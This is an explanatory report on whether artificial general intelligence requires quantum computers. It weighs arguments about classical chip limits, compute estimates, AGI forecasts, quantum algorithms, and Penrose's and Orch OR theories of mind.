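# Does AGI Need a Quantum Computer? Hardware Limits and AGI Timelines

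## Classical and quantum computers, and what it means for hardware to limit AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, writing, planning, and learning a new subject. All leading AI systems today run on classical computers, which store and process information as bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer holds information in the quantum states of physical systems, such as single atoms or superconducting circuits, and for certain problems it needs far fewer steps than any known classical method. Existing quantum computers are still experimental.

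Some people argue that classical computers can never reach AGI and that it will need a quantum computer, often one with a million qubits (a qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit). Others think classical chips are enough, or that their limits will slow AGI down without stopping it. Much of this dispute is about physics and engineering, but some of it comes from people using "AGI" to mean different things.

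### What counts as AGI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes this definition and argues that it is not general at all, because it takes humans as the measure and leaves out physical tasks such as walking. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks after it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI then came to mean roughly what a person can do sitting at a computer. This narrower meaning is convenient for a question about computing hardware because it leaves out motors and sensors.

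*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a numerical score for AGI, using the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as the standard. It takes ten broad abilities from a long-established theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and weights each at 10%, so that 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. These totals don't show what would close the gap. Adding long-term memory, for example, might require more computation, or a different design running on the same chips.

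*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that people differ enormously in ability, schooling and access to tools, so "human-level" has no fixed reference point. This is a fair objection to using "human-level" as a mathematical definition. Forecasters could work with a rough standard if they all used the same one, but they use different ones.

Whether Tim Dettmers thought classical computers could run AGI depended on how he defined it. Dettmers was a PhD student at the University of Washington who worked on very large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply). He commented in *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* (2020), an online discussion in which people posted their probabilities for when AGI would arrive. He first defined AGI as a system that makes no "silly" mistakes and responds as a competent human would, which he believed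 would be "physically impossible with classical computers". He then relaxed the definition in the same comment. For a system that may make stupid mistakes and only has to solve problems better than humans on average, his forecast was close to that of Ethan Perez, another participant. Perez gave a 25% chance that developers would reach AGI between 2024 and 2037 just by scaling up and combining existing techniques.

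Nothing about chips changes between those two statements. *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, a summary by one of the organisers, identifies Dettmers's definition as the source of a substantially different forecast. Fourteen people took part. Their individual medians ran from 2030 to beyond 2100, and their combined median, weighted by readers' votes, was June 2047. Dettmers attributed his forecast to his background in hardware as well as his definition, so the definition probably doesn't explain all of the difference, but changing it is enough to move him from "never on these machines" to "quite possibly within twenty years".

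The strict definition is hard to defend as a test of human-level ability, because competent humans often make silly mistakes. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego make this argument in a Comment in *Nature*. As Johnson reports for the university, they hold that error does not rule out intelligence in people and should not rule it out in machines, and they conclude that current language models already count as AGI. The problem with that conclusion is that a system can get strong results in many fields and still lack another ability entirely, as the zeros for long-term memory show. The definition at the start of this section falls between these two positions. A system can meet it despite occasional mistakes, but not if it is unable to do some large class of cognitive work.

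### Compute for training and for running a model

Researchers count computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 0.31 by 2.7, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does each second. "Compute" is the total FLOP an AI system uses, and the term covers two quite different amounts.

Running a model means using it to produce answers. Suppose a language model has 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned. Each token (a word or piece of a word) that it reads or writes takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 200 billion FLOP. A 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP.

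Training sets the model's parameters. The computer makes the model predict each token of a vast text, then works backwards through the model to find how every parameter should change. This takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model. With 10 trillion tokens of text, training this imaginary model takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as producing thirty billion answers. The largest supercomputers do around 10^18 FLOP/s, according to *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s*. At that rate, with no time lost, training would take ten weeks and an answer would take a five-thousandth of a second.

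The effect of a compute shortage therefore depends on whether it limits training or running. If nobody can afford the training run, there is no AGI. If training is affordable but running the model is too expensive, AGI exists but works slowly, in few copies, or only for people with a great deal of money. Comparisons with the speed of the human brain concern the compute needed to run a model, and they are imprecise. The same essay gives a range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s.

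### What a quantum computer does

A bit is 0 or 1. A qubit's state consists of two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. When neither amplitude is zero, the qubit is in superposition. Nobody can read the amplitudes directly. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, each with a probability equal to the square of the size of its amplitude, and destroys the superposition.

A qubit differs from a tossed coin because its amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative and so can cancel. Physicists call this interference, and a single qubit can show it. Suppose a qubit starts at 0 and goes through an operation called a Hadamard gate. Both amplitudes become 1/√2, about 0.71, so a measurement would give 0 or 1 with equal probability. Now suppose the qubit goes through the same gate again without being measured. The gate turns 0 into equal positive amounts of 0 and 1, but it turns 1 into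 a positive amount of 0 and an equal negative amount of 1. The amplitude for 1 therefore receives +1/2 from the 0 part and −1/2 from the 1 part, which add to zero. The amplitude for 0 receives +1/2 from each, which add to one. A measurement now always gives 0, whereas a coin is as random after two tosses as after one.

Each added qubit doubles the number of amplitudes, so two qubits have four and a hundred have 2^100, more than any classical computer could store. This does not mean that a quantum computer tries every possible answer at once and reads off the best, though the physicist Michio Kaku described it in similar terms to Fortune (2023). He said that a digital calculator works out a mouse's path through a maze junction by junction, which takes forever, while a quantum computer "instantly analyzes all possible trajectories simultaneously".

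A quantum computer can hold a million routes through a maze in superposition and apply one calculation to all of them together, marking the route that leads out. But a measurement returns one route at random, so the chance of getting the right one is one in a million, the same as guessing. To do better, the programmer needs a sequence of operations that shrinks the amplitudes of the wrong routes and increases that of the right one. For a blind search, where wrong routes give no clue to the right one, Grover's algorithm of 1996 does this in about 800 rounds, while a classical computer would check 500,000 routes on average. This quadratic speedup, which reduces the number of steps to about its square root, is valuable but doesn't make the search instant.

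Some problems have a regular structure that interference can exploit much further. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that factoring large numbers is one of them. Quantum computers have an exponential speedup on this problem, meaning that their advantage over the best known classical method multiplies as the number grows. Most problems lack such structure, as the physicist Chad Orzel (2025) stresses in *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI*. He writes that a quantum computer could run an ordinary program, but it would go through the same steps far more slowly because today's qubits cannot flip nearly as fast as ordinary bits. He advises readers to stop listening to anyone who calls quantum computing the key to AI, which goes a little too far. Quantum computers could matter for AI by speeding up only the particular linear algebra that takes up AI systems' computing time, and Orzel himself says it is "not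 at all clear" that this is the right kind of problem for a quantum speedup.

A physical qubit is a single device that, unlike an ideal qubit in theory, makes frequent errors. Aaronson's *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* reports better than 99.9% accuracy for two-qubit operations on several kinds of hardware in 2025, which still allows up to one error in a thousand operations. Engineers use quantum error correction to combine many physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit. MIT Technology Review's *Quantum computing has a hype problem* (2022) counts only logical qubits as doing the computing, while the remaining hardware corrects errors.

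### Impossible, late or expensive

A limit is binding if relaxing it would bring AGI sooner. If good enough chips will exist in 2035 but researchers will not find the right algorithms until 2040, hardware is not binding, and having the chips in 2032 would not bring AGI sooner. If the algorithms come in 2035 and the chips in 2040, hardware is binding and delays AGI by five years. Real cases are less tidy, because researchers use chips to look for algorithms, so a shortage of chips can slow that search.

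People who say that hardware limits AGI may mean that AGI is impossible on a certain kind of machine. Dettmers makes this claim about classical computers, at least under his strict definition. If he is right, spending more time and money on classical computers will not produce AGI, which would require a different kind of machine.

They may instead mean that AGI will come later. Perez, in the same thread, gave a 5% probability to researchers having the right ideas by 2100 but still lacking the compute. Another participant revisited his forecast after a year and lowered his probability of AGI by 2025, because a ten-thousandfold increase in compute would require new chip factories. Yet his median moved earlier, to 2030. Companies do build such factories, but slowly, so a limit of this kind can push back the earliest dates without much affecting the later ones.

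Or they may mean only that AGI will cost more. If chips stop becoming more energy-efficient, the electricity bill for a given amount of compute stops falling. A developer who pays that bill gets AGI just as soon. The cost delays AGI only if it exceeds what anyone is willing to spend, and then only until prices fall or budgets grow.

Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another. Slower progress in chips is a good reason to expect AGI to cost more and perhaps arrive later. To conclude that it will never arrive, someone has to show that AGI needs more compute than any affordable number of classical chips could supply, which requires estimating both what AGI needs and what chips can do.

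### The million-qubit claim in four steps

Put as a single sentence, the claim that AGI needs a million-qubit computer is hard to test. It comes apart into four steps:

1. **Classical computers cannot reach AGI.** The case for this is in "The view that physics rules out AGI on classical computers" and the case against it in "The view that classical computers are enough". The numbers that should decide between them are in "How much computation human-level AI needs" and "How far classical computing can still grow".
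2. **A quantum computer would supply what is missing.** "The view that intelligence calls for quantum computing" has the arguments from the nature of minds and brains, and "Whether quantum algorithms would speed up machine learning" has the evidence from algorithms.
3. **About a million qubits is the right size.** The test is in "What a million-qubit computer could do and when one might exist".
4. **AGI must therefore wait for that machine.** This adds the assumption that nothing else gets there first, whether a smaller quantum computer or some other new hardware. The likely date of a million-qubit machine is in the same section as its uses, and "How much a shortage of compute would delay AGI" deals with the possibility that the wait is for more ordinary chips.

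The conclusion depends on all four. If classical computers are enough, a quantum computer might still make AGI cheaper or bring it sooner, but nobody has to wait for one. If neither classical nor quantum computers are enough, either AGI is never built or it runs on some other kind of hardware. Dettmers expected that people would never reach AGI if quantum computers failed.

Any claim about how many qubits AGI would need requires its own argument, and Dettmers, though pessimistic about classical chips, gave no qubit count. In a forum exchange with owlbite, Strilanc cites an estimate that factoring the 2,048-bit numbers behind a widely used form of encryption would take 1,400 logical qubits, or about a million physical ones. Such an estimate starts from a known algorithm and counts its operations. Dettmers wrote that it was not clear what quantum algorithms for AI would even look like, so there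 are no operations to count. Anyone who claims that AGI needs a million qubits also has to say whether they are physical or logical, since a million logical qubits would require a vastly larger machine.

Someone can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. If they give each of the four steps an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, they should give the whole claim about a 41% chance.

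## The view that physics rules out AGI on classical computers

The million-qubit claim starts from the idea that classical computers cannot reach AGI. Dettmers wrote about this in 2015, restated his view in the August 2020 forecasting thread, and argued against AGI on physical grounds again in a December 2025 essay. The 2020 comment and the 2025 essay overlap, but only the comment covers quantum computers.

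### Why chips would run out of room

The 2020 argument rests on the premise that intelligence depends on how much computation a system can do. Dettmers pointed to mammals, whose intelligence he thought was limited by the energy they can get from food, and to AI systems, whose compute requirements had been climbing for years. If he is right, human-level AI needs roughly the computing power of a human brain, and the question is whether engineers can build a machine with that much.

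He thought they could not, because of five limits on chips:

- No part of a chip can be smaller than an atom, so engineers cannot go on shrinking transistors, the switches that do the computing.
- A given area of chip can shed only so much heat. Stacking circuits in layers adds heat without adding much surface to cool them.
- Manufacturers print circuits with lasers, and finer patterns come out with more defects.
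- No signal travels faster than light, which covers 10 centimetres during one cycle of a chip running at three billion cycles a second.
- The fast memory on a chip, known as SRAM, does not speed up in proportion to its size.

Dettmers expected chips to hit all of these limits within a couple of years. He considered another hundredfold increase in capability realistic and called anything beyond that wishful thinking. Wafer-scale chips, which use a whole disc of silicon as one processor, would give a large boost but still leave computers far short of the brain.

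Adding chips speeds up training only up to a point, after which it makes training slower. Dettmers argued that chips working on one model have to keep exchanging results, and that this gets harder as their number grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that a training step on 100 chips takes 10 seconds of arithmetic and 1 second of exchanging results. On 1,000 chips, the arithmetic takes 1 second and the exchange takes 4, so the step takes 5 seconds. On 10,000 chips, the arithmetic takes almost no time but the exchange takes 16 seconds, so the step is slower than it was on 100. Dettmers wrote that even in 2020, doubling the number of chips sometimes doubled the training time.

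He allowed a further tenfold to hundredfold gain for models that cope better with being spread out, such as mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. If this gain multiplies with the one from hardware, the total is between a thousandfold and ten-thousandfold. His conclusion therefore holds only if AGI needs over ten thousand times what computers could do in 2020. He wrote that computers would fall "very, very far short" of human processing, but gave no figure in the comment. The brain estimate behind his view dates from 2015 and is in "How much computation human-level AI needs".

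Perez accepted much of this but reached a different forecast because he disagreed about how much compute AGI needs. He took his numbers for the limits of scaling mostly from conversations with Dettmers, and he too expected serious trouble with communication between chips once models were a thousand times the size of GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020. But he thought a model within that limit might be enough for AGI, at least after another hundredfold gain from better designs.

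Dettmers also expected that AI models would not improve much after chips hit these limits. If by a couple of years he meant 2022 or 2023, he was wrong about the timing, because GPT-5 scored roughly twice as high as GPT-4 on the AGI scale devised by Hendrycks and colleagues. Progress could still stall at a higher level of capability.

### Limits of physics and limits of factories

Some of the obstacles in the argument come from the technology of the time. A model a thousand times the size of GPT-3 would have 175 trillion parameters and take up about 350 terabytes. The A100, a leading AI chip in 2020, had 40 gigabytes of memory and could read all of it in a fortieth of a second, but storing the model would take 8,750 of these chips. A participant in *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* pointed out that 350 terabytes of solid-state storage cost only $40,000. But that storage would deliver only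 one or two terabytes a second, so reading the model once would take three to six minutes.

This participant attributed the problem to existing kinds of memory, not to a physical law. They listed several ways around it, including denser types of fast memory, chips packed more closely together and optical links between machines. They could not rule out that an effort like the Manhattan Project would produce models of a quintillion parameters, millions of times the size of GPT-3, within fifteen years. Both this view and Dettmers's prediction that these technologies would fail were guesses, because the technologies were mostly unproven at this scale.

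The same participant argued that the speed of light is much less of a problem than it sounds. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel from one neuron to the next, and light covers 1,500 kilometres in that time, which is nearly the radius of the Moon. A computer the size of the Moon could therefore keep pace with a brain. This argument works better for running a model than for training one, because developers want to finish a training run in months, so each step has to follow the last much faster than a brain would need.

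Another participant asked Dettmers whether he thought the brain was a quantum computer. He replied that as far as he knew it was not, at least not in a way that would help it much with computing. He thought machines could never match its density, because the brain packs in many orders of magnitude more computation than any classical computer people will ever design, on about 20 watts. He argued that a silicon copy would overheat. Even if room-temperature superconductors solved the heat problem, he saw no way to manufacture one. Memory makers could add only a few extra layers to a chip, and so many of the results were faulty that the process was barely profitable. He also didn't expect anyone to build a brain from biological parts, because that would require understanding it protein by protein, and the instruments are too large to measure so many tiny, closely packed things.

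This reply undercuts the phrase "physically impossible". A brain consists of atoms, gives off heat and sends signals far more slowly than light. If it computes without useful quantum effects, then physics permits human-level classical computation on 20 watts, and Dettmers is claiming that people will never be able to manufacture it. He may be right for a long time, but faulty layers are a manufacturing problem, and manufacturing has improved before.

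An AI system also doesn't have to be as small as a brain. If a warehouse of chips can do the work, their low density makes the system more expensive and increases its electricity use, but doesn't prevent AGI. The argument against AGI on classical computers then depends almost entirely on the claim that adding chips to a cluster stops helping before the cluster is large enough for AGI.

Dettmers allowed that machines might reach superhuman computing power by other routes. He thought the resulting intelligence would not count as AGI because it would be very different from a human's, though perhaps superior in many respects. It might well count under a definition based on which cognitive tasks a system can do.

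### The quantum exception

In 2020, Dettmers saw quantum computing as the only real possibility because he believed its power was growing double exponentially, a trend known as Neven's law (examined in "What a million-qubit computer could do and when one might exist"). He thought its value for AI depended on error correction. If the burden of correcting errors also grew exponentially, quantum computers would be interesting for chemistry but useless for AI. If it grew more slowly, they would overtake classical computers in 2035 and be far more powerful by 2037.

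His forecast for AGI therefore peaked between 2035 and 2037. It fell to zero afterwards because he thought that if quantum computers did not work, nothing else would. He changed his graph after a friend advised him to put the probability of "never" in the bin for dates after 2100.

Dettmers was much less confident about this route than the dates suggest. He wrote that the data so far pointed to the burden of error correction growing exponentially, which would make quantum computers useless for AI. He also worried about getting data into a quantum computer fast enough to keep it in use. Text involves little data, while images and video involve a lot, so even a successful quantum computer might produce excellent language systems without producing AGI.

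In this argument, the quantum computer only supplies a very large amount of computing power. It does not reproduce anything special about minds, since Dettmers thought brains worked without useful quantum effects. The extra power would help only if the quantum computer could speed up the calculations that AI systems do, and he had no algorithm to suggest for this.

### The 2025 essay

In the years between, Dettmers developed widely used quantization methods. Quantization stores a model's parameters in fewer bits so that the model takes up less memory, and is unrelated to quantum computing. Dettmers (2026), in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, recalls leaving the field in August 2024, partly because efficiency research was bringing smaller and smaller gains. His essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published on 10 December 2025, makes a similar argument about AI hardware as a whole.

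Much of the essay is about the resources needed to move data. Before a chip can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch them from memory. Smaller transistors make the multiplication more efficient, but they help much less with the fetching. Dettmers says the resources needed for fetching grow with the square of the distance. He notes that a chip's memory caches all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because the data has further to travel. He says memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. A manufacturer could easily make a chip capable of 10^19 FLOP/s, but no memory could supply it with numbers fast enough.

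The imaginary 100-billion-parameter model from the previous section shows how this happens. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 200 gigabytes, all of which the computer has to read to write one token. With an A100's memory, which delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, this takes an eighth of a second. The token needs only 200 billion FLOP, so the computer averages 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, however fast it can do arithmetic. Operators get around this by answering many users at once, so that one reading of the parameters serves them all. Dettmers similarly says that large models are cheap to run only for a company with a great many users.

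Dettmers also claims that the performance per dollar of GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, peaked around 2018. He attributes the gains since then to features that manufacturers could add only once, such as special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, faster memory, and arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits per number. There is little room to go below 4 bits. But a developer who bought chips in 2025 still got the benefit of all these gains, so the claim is best read as a prediction that such gains are about to stop. He expected improvements in how companies connect racks of chips to run out too, in 2026 or 2027. The section "How far classical computing can still grow" compares these claims with measured prices and performance.

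He then combines this with a general rule that steady progress requires exponentially growing resources. Suppose each equal step in AI performance takes ten times as much compute as the one before. If chips also become ten times cheaper between steps, every step costs the same, say $100 million. If chips stop getting cheaper, the next three steps cost $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. Dettmers believes AI has moved from the first situation to the second, and that scaling has "maybe one, maybe two more years" left, until December 2027 at the latest.

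Dettmers calls further scaling "physically infeasible", but in this example developers run out of money before they reach a physical limit. An end to scaling rules out AGI only if AGI needs more scaling than developers can afford and better software cannot make up the difference. Dettmers also argues that software has little room to improve, because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is close to the physical optimum and new ideas in a mature field are mostly refinements of old ones.

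Some of his own evidence counts against his argument. In the same essay he says that two Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, have reached the frontier without needing many resources, and he warns the leading laboratories that their hardware could become a liability if research brings larger gains than scale. His work on coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks in many steps) is another example. He started with a small model of 8 billion parameters that solved essentially none of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Matching the function names it got wrong to the nearest real ones raised its score to 7%. Making sure its commands were properly closed raised it to 14%, and further changes of this kind raised it to 24%, about level with GPT-4o, a well-known commercial model. These changes fixed clumsy mistakes, and the gains from such fixes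 also run out, but they are still hard to reconcile with his 2020 view that intelligence is all about compute.

Dettmers also argues from biology, writing that human brains have reached their maximum size because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support herself and a child with a larger brain, and that digital computers are close to limits of the same kind. The comparison is weak because a data centre draws its power from the electricity grid and is limited by the supply and price of electricity.

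His definition of AGI had also changed by 2025. In 2020 he required a system that makes no silly mistakes, but in the essay he requires one that can do everything humans do, including physical work. He thinks robots will have little impact because data from the physical world is too expensive to collect, factories already have specialised machines, and much of the remaining work, such as unloading a dishwasher, is hardly worth automating. Even if he is right about robots, that has little bearing on whether a computer could match humans at cognitive tasks.

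Dettmers doesn't mention quantum computing in the essay. The chip improvements he still expects are faster memory and better ways of packaging small chips together. The essay isn't evidence that he has given up on quantum computers, but it also doesn't support the view that AGI needs one.

Dettmers is pessimistic about AGI but not sceptical of AI in general. On 13 January 2026, after eight months of using agents for his own work, he wrote that they should produce more than 90% of all code and text. He said an AI model had generated over 95% of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from his dictation. But he also spent more than 100 hours building a system to handle his email and found that he was faster without it. He described a limit on how much AI people can run, which is much milder than a limit on what AI can ever do. He argued that there will never be enough GPUs for agents to do everything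 at once, so people will still have to direct them even when they can do everything.

### A 0.4% chance by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) draws on pessimism about hardware to estimate the chance of transformative AGI by that date at 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics and a background in the chip industry. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%.

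Their standard is much stricter than this report's definition of AGI. Transformative AGI must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than $25 an hour, and be in use on a large scale. A machine as intelligent as a human but very expensive to run would not qualify. They split the path to transformative AGI into ten steps and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

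| Step | Type | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the necessary algorithms | Software | 60% |
| AI can pick up skills in less time than people need | Software | 40% |
| Doing one person's work costs under $25 an hour to run | Software and hardware | 16% |
| Good robots become cheap and plentiful | Hardware | 60% |
| Output of chips and electricity grows enough | Hardware | 46% |
| Regulation does not stop it | Society | 70% |
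| AI does not itself cause a delay | Society | 90% |
| War does not stop it | Society | 70% |
| A pandemic does not stop it | Society | 90% |
| An economic depression does not stop it | Society | 95% |

The probabilities of the three steps that involve hardware multiply to 4.4%, and those of the other seven to 9%. Unlimited free computing and perfect robots would therefore raise the forecast only from 0.4% to 9%. An AGI that does only cognitive work doesn't need the robot step, and without it the forecast is 0.7%.

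The lowest figure, 16%, comes from comparing computers with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain does 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, and that this much computing cost about $1 million an hour in 2023, some five orders of magnitude too expensive. They expect hardware to improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude within fifteen years, so AGI would be affordable by then only if it needed no more than a thousandth of the computation they attribute to the brain. They give an 80% chance that AGI's requirement is within four orders of magnitude of the brain's in either direction. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance that AGI needs a thousandth of the brain's computation or less is about 17%, close to their 16%.

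The result is therefore very sensitive to the estimate for the brain. If the true figure is a thousand times lower, the same curve gives 50% for this step, and the overall forecast triples to about 1.2%. The forecast would rise further because the world would need fewer chips. The estimates for the chip step range from about 100,000 silicon wafers, which would be easy to make, to about a billion, which would be nearly impossible.

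Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do not claim that AGI is impossible on classical computers. They think transformative AGI is rather likely by 2100. They see no real successor to the transistor and are almost certain that any transformative AGI built by 2043 would run on transistors. Sanders studied possible alternatives to transistors, including quantum computing, for his doctorate.

A common objection to forecasts like this one is that multiplying many probabilities almost automatically gives a tiny number. For example, ten steps at 60% each have a combined probability of 0.6%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that their method nearly always produces low odds, but they defend it against two errors.

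One error is to treat linked steps as independent. If a single breakthrough would deliver two steps, each with a 50% chance, the chance of both is 50%, but multiplying gives 25%. They reply that their probabilities already account for the earlier steps. For example, they give chips and electricity a 46% chance in a world that is on its way to AGI and building factories and power plants much faster than today.

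The other error is to include a step that developers could bypass. The paper responds that its steps are worded broadly and are not tied to any particular algorithm or design.

The first reply is right in principle but hard to apply. By the fourth step, forecasters have to imagine a world in which AI already learns faster than people and works for less than $25 an hour. Huge numbers of such systems could be working on better robots, so 60% looks low. Making the same kind of mistake at several steps produces a total that is far too low. Adding ten percentage points to every step, up to a maximum of 100%, raises the result almost sixfold, to 2.3%, which is still not near the judges' range. Reaching that range would take much higher probabilities at several steps, and the 16% for running costs has the most room to rise.

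## The view that intelligence calls for quantum computing

People who think AGI needs quantum computing usually give one of two reasons. The first is that AI will need more computing power than classical machines can supply, and quantum computers will provide it. The second is that the human brain itself uses quantum effects, so a machine without them could not match a human. The two arguments are independent, and Dettmers accepted only the first.

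### Quantum computers as a source of computing power

Peter Chapman headed IonQ, a company that builds quantum computers out of trapped ions, so he had a commercial interest in the question. In 2019 he told GeekWire, "I think you need a quantum computer to solve strong AI", using an older name for AGI. In VentureBeat's 2020 article *IonQ CEO Peter Chapman on how quantum computing will change the future*, he was a little more careful, calling it "likely" that strong AI is quantum mechanical.

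Chapman reasoned that the brain is an electrochemical computer, not just an electrical one. He thought classical computers were too weak to simulate the chemistry inside a neuron's dendrites, axon and synapses, the parts that receive, carry and pass on signals. He expected this to remain true even after a million years of Moore's law, the trend for chips to double in power about every two years. He then quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, who said that anyone who wants to simulate nature had better do it quantum mechanically. Chapman's argument is about the computing power needed to simulate neurons, and he doesn't claim that neurons are themselves quantum computers.

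The argument works only if AGI has to simulate that chemistry. Artificial neural networks simulate no chemistry, yet they have got more than halfway to AGI on the scale devised by Hendrycks and colleagues since Chapman wrote that they had achieved "very limited success". If AGI did need a full simulation, a million qubits would not be nearly enough. A typical animal cell contains about 10^14 atoms, so giving each atom in one neuron a single qubit would take a hundred million machines of that size. A practical simulation would treat only a few important atoms quantum mechanically and the rest classically, but nobody has shown that thinking depends on getting even those few exactly right.

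Chapman told VentureBeat that he hadn't spent enough time on machine learning, the method behind today's AI, to understand whether quantum computers would help with it. In a later email he listed some likely benefits, such as shorter training times, but IonQ was leaving that work to its customers.

Maria Spiropulu and Hartmut Neven develop the argument further in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026). Both have a stake in quantum technology. Spiropulu is a physicist at Caltech and a co-founder of Bohr Quantum Technology, a quantum networking company. Neven founded Google's quantum computing laboratory and still leads it. They predict that AI will have become "Quantum AI" by its hundredth birthday, which would be 2056, counting from the field's usual founding date.

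They point to the energy needed to train a large language model, about 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity, or as much as a nuclear power plant produces in ten hours. To show how a quantum computer might reduce this, they describe an algorithm for training certain neural networks. Classical training that passes n examples t times through a network with roughly n adjustable numbers takes about t × n² steps. The quantum algorithm would spend about n steps loading the examples into a quantum state and then only t × log(n) steps on training. With a trillion examples and ten passes, it would take about 10^12 steps instead of 10^25.

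The comparison leaves out how much slower each quantum step is. It also depends on a quantum memory that can hold all the data, and Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build one that is both reliable and affordable. They claim only that quantum processors "may help" with AI's demand for compute, so on this point they present quantum computing as useful rather than necessary. The section "Whether quantum algorithms would speed up machine learning" covers the evidence for such speedups.

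Spiropulu and Neven make a stronger claim about what AI could do with a quantum computer. Factoring a 2,048-bit number would take a classical supercomputer trillions of years but a quantum computer only hours. Quantum computers could also simulate the fuel in a fusion reactor under conditions that are almost impossible to measure. But people can't do these things unaided either, so a machine doesn't have to do them to match a human. A classical AGI could send such problems to a quantum computer and use the answers. Spiropulu and Neven compare a quantum computer to a programmable physics or chemistry laboratory that produces data for AI to learn from, and a human chemist uses a laboratory in much the same way.

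The most general argument for this view is that physics determines which operations a computer can perform, so the most advanced AI will eventually use the most powerful operations that physics allows. This may well be true of the best AI that anyone could ever build, but AGI is a much lower standard.

### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

The physicist and mathematician Roger Penrose claims that no computer program can reproduce human understanding. His argument, which he developed in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), is based on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer could use to derive theorems mechanically. The argument goes roughly as follows:

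1. Take any consistent formal system that covers ordinary arithmetic. Gödel showed how to write a statement about numbers that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". A consistent system cannot prove it, so the statement is true.
2. Suppose a program could reproduce everything that human mathematicians are able to establish. Its results would be the theorems of some formal system.
3. Mathematicians trust their own methods, so they accept that this system is consistent. They can then follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the unprovable statement is true.
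4. They have now established something that the program cannot, which contradicts step 2. No such program can exist.
5. A computer can simulate all the known laws of physics, at least in principle. The brain must therefore depend on some law that physicists have not yet found.

Step 3 is the weakest. Gödel's theorem shows that the statement is true if the system is consistent, and a computer can prove that much too. To conclude that the statement is true, mathematicians would have to know that the system describing their own reasoning is consistent. That system would be enormously complicated, and mathematicians have been wrong about the consistency of far simpler ones. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the system that Gottlob Frege had designed as a foundation for arithmetic. Penrose replies that mathematicians find and correct such errors, and that his argument depends on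 what they can establish in principle. But correcting past errors doesn't prove that none are left.

Penrose's argument also does little to rule out AGI in the sense used here. Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems, so it doesn't apply to a program that sometimes contradicts itself. An AGI can make occasional mistakes, just as people do.

### Quantum states in microtubules

Penrose thought the missing physics might lie where quantum mechanics meets gravity. He and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, proposed a place in the brain where this physics could act, in a theory they called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, by Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, describes how it is supposed to work.

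Microtubules are hollow tubes that are part of the scaffolding inside cells. Their walls are made of a protein called tubulin, which can switch between slightly different shapes. In the theory, many tubulins enter a superposition of shapes together and carry out a quantum computation. Each shape puts the protein's mass in a slightly different place. Because mass bends space and time, the superposition also involves different geometries of space and time. Penrose believes that such a superposition is unstable and collapses by itself, and does so sooner when the masses involved are larger. With a billion tubulins, spread over about a thousand neurons, collapse would take about half a second. According to the theory, no computer could calculate the outcome, which would then influence how the neurons behave.

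All this requires the superposition to survive until gravity ends it. Quantum states are fragile because anything that interacts with them can carry away information about which state they are in, and the interference between the possibilities then disappears. Physicists call this decoherence. Builders of quantum computers often cool their machines to near absolute zero to slow it, whereas the brain is warm and wet.

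In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated how long quantum states could last in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its outer membrane, which is roughly 10 nanometres thick. If the neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, each ion would be on both sides of the membrane at once. A single collision with a water molecule reveals which side an ion is on, and any one ion has such a collision within about 10^-14 seconds. With a million ions, the first collision comes a million times sooner, after about 10^-20 seconds.

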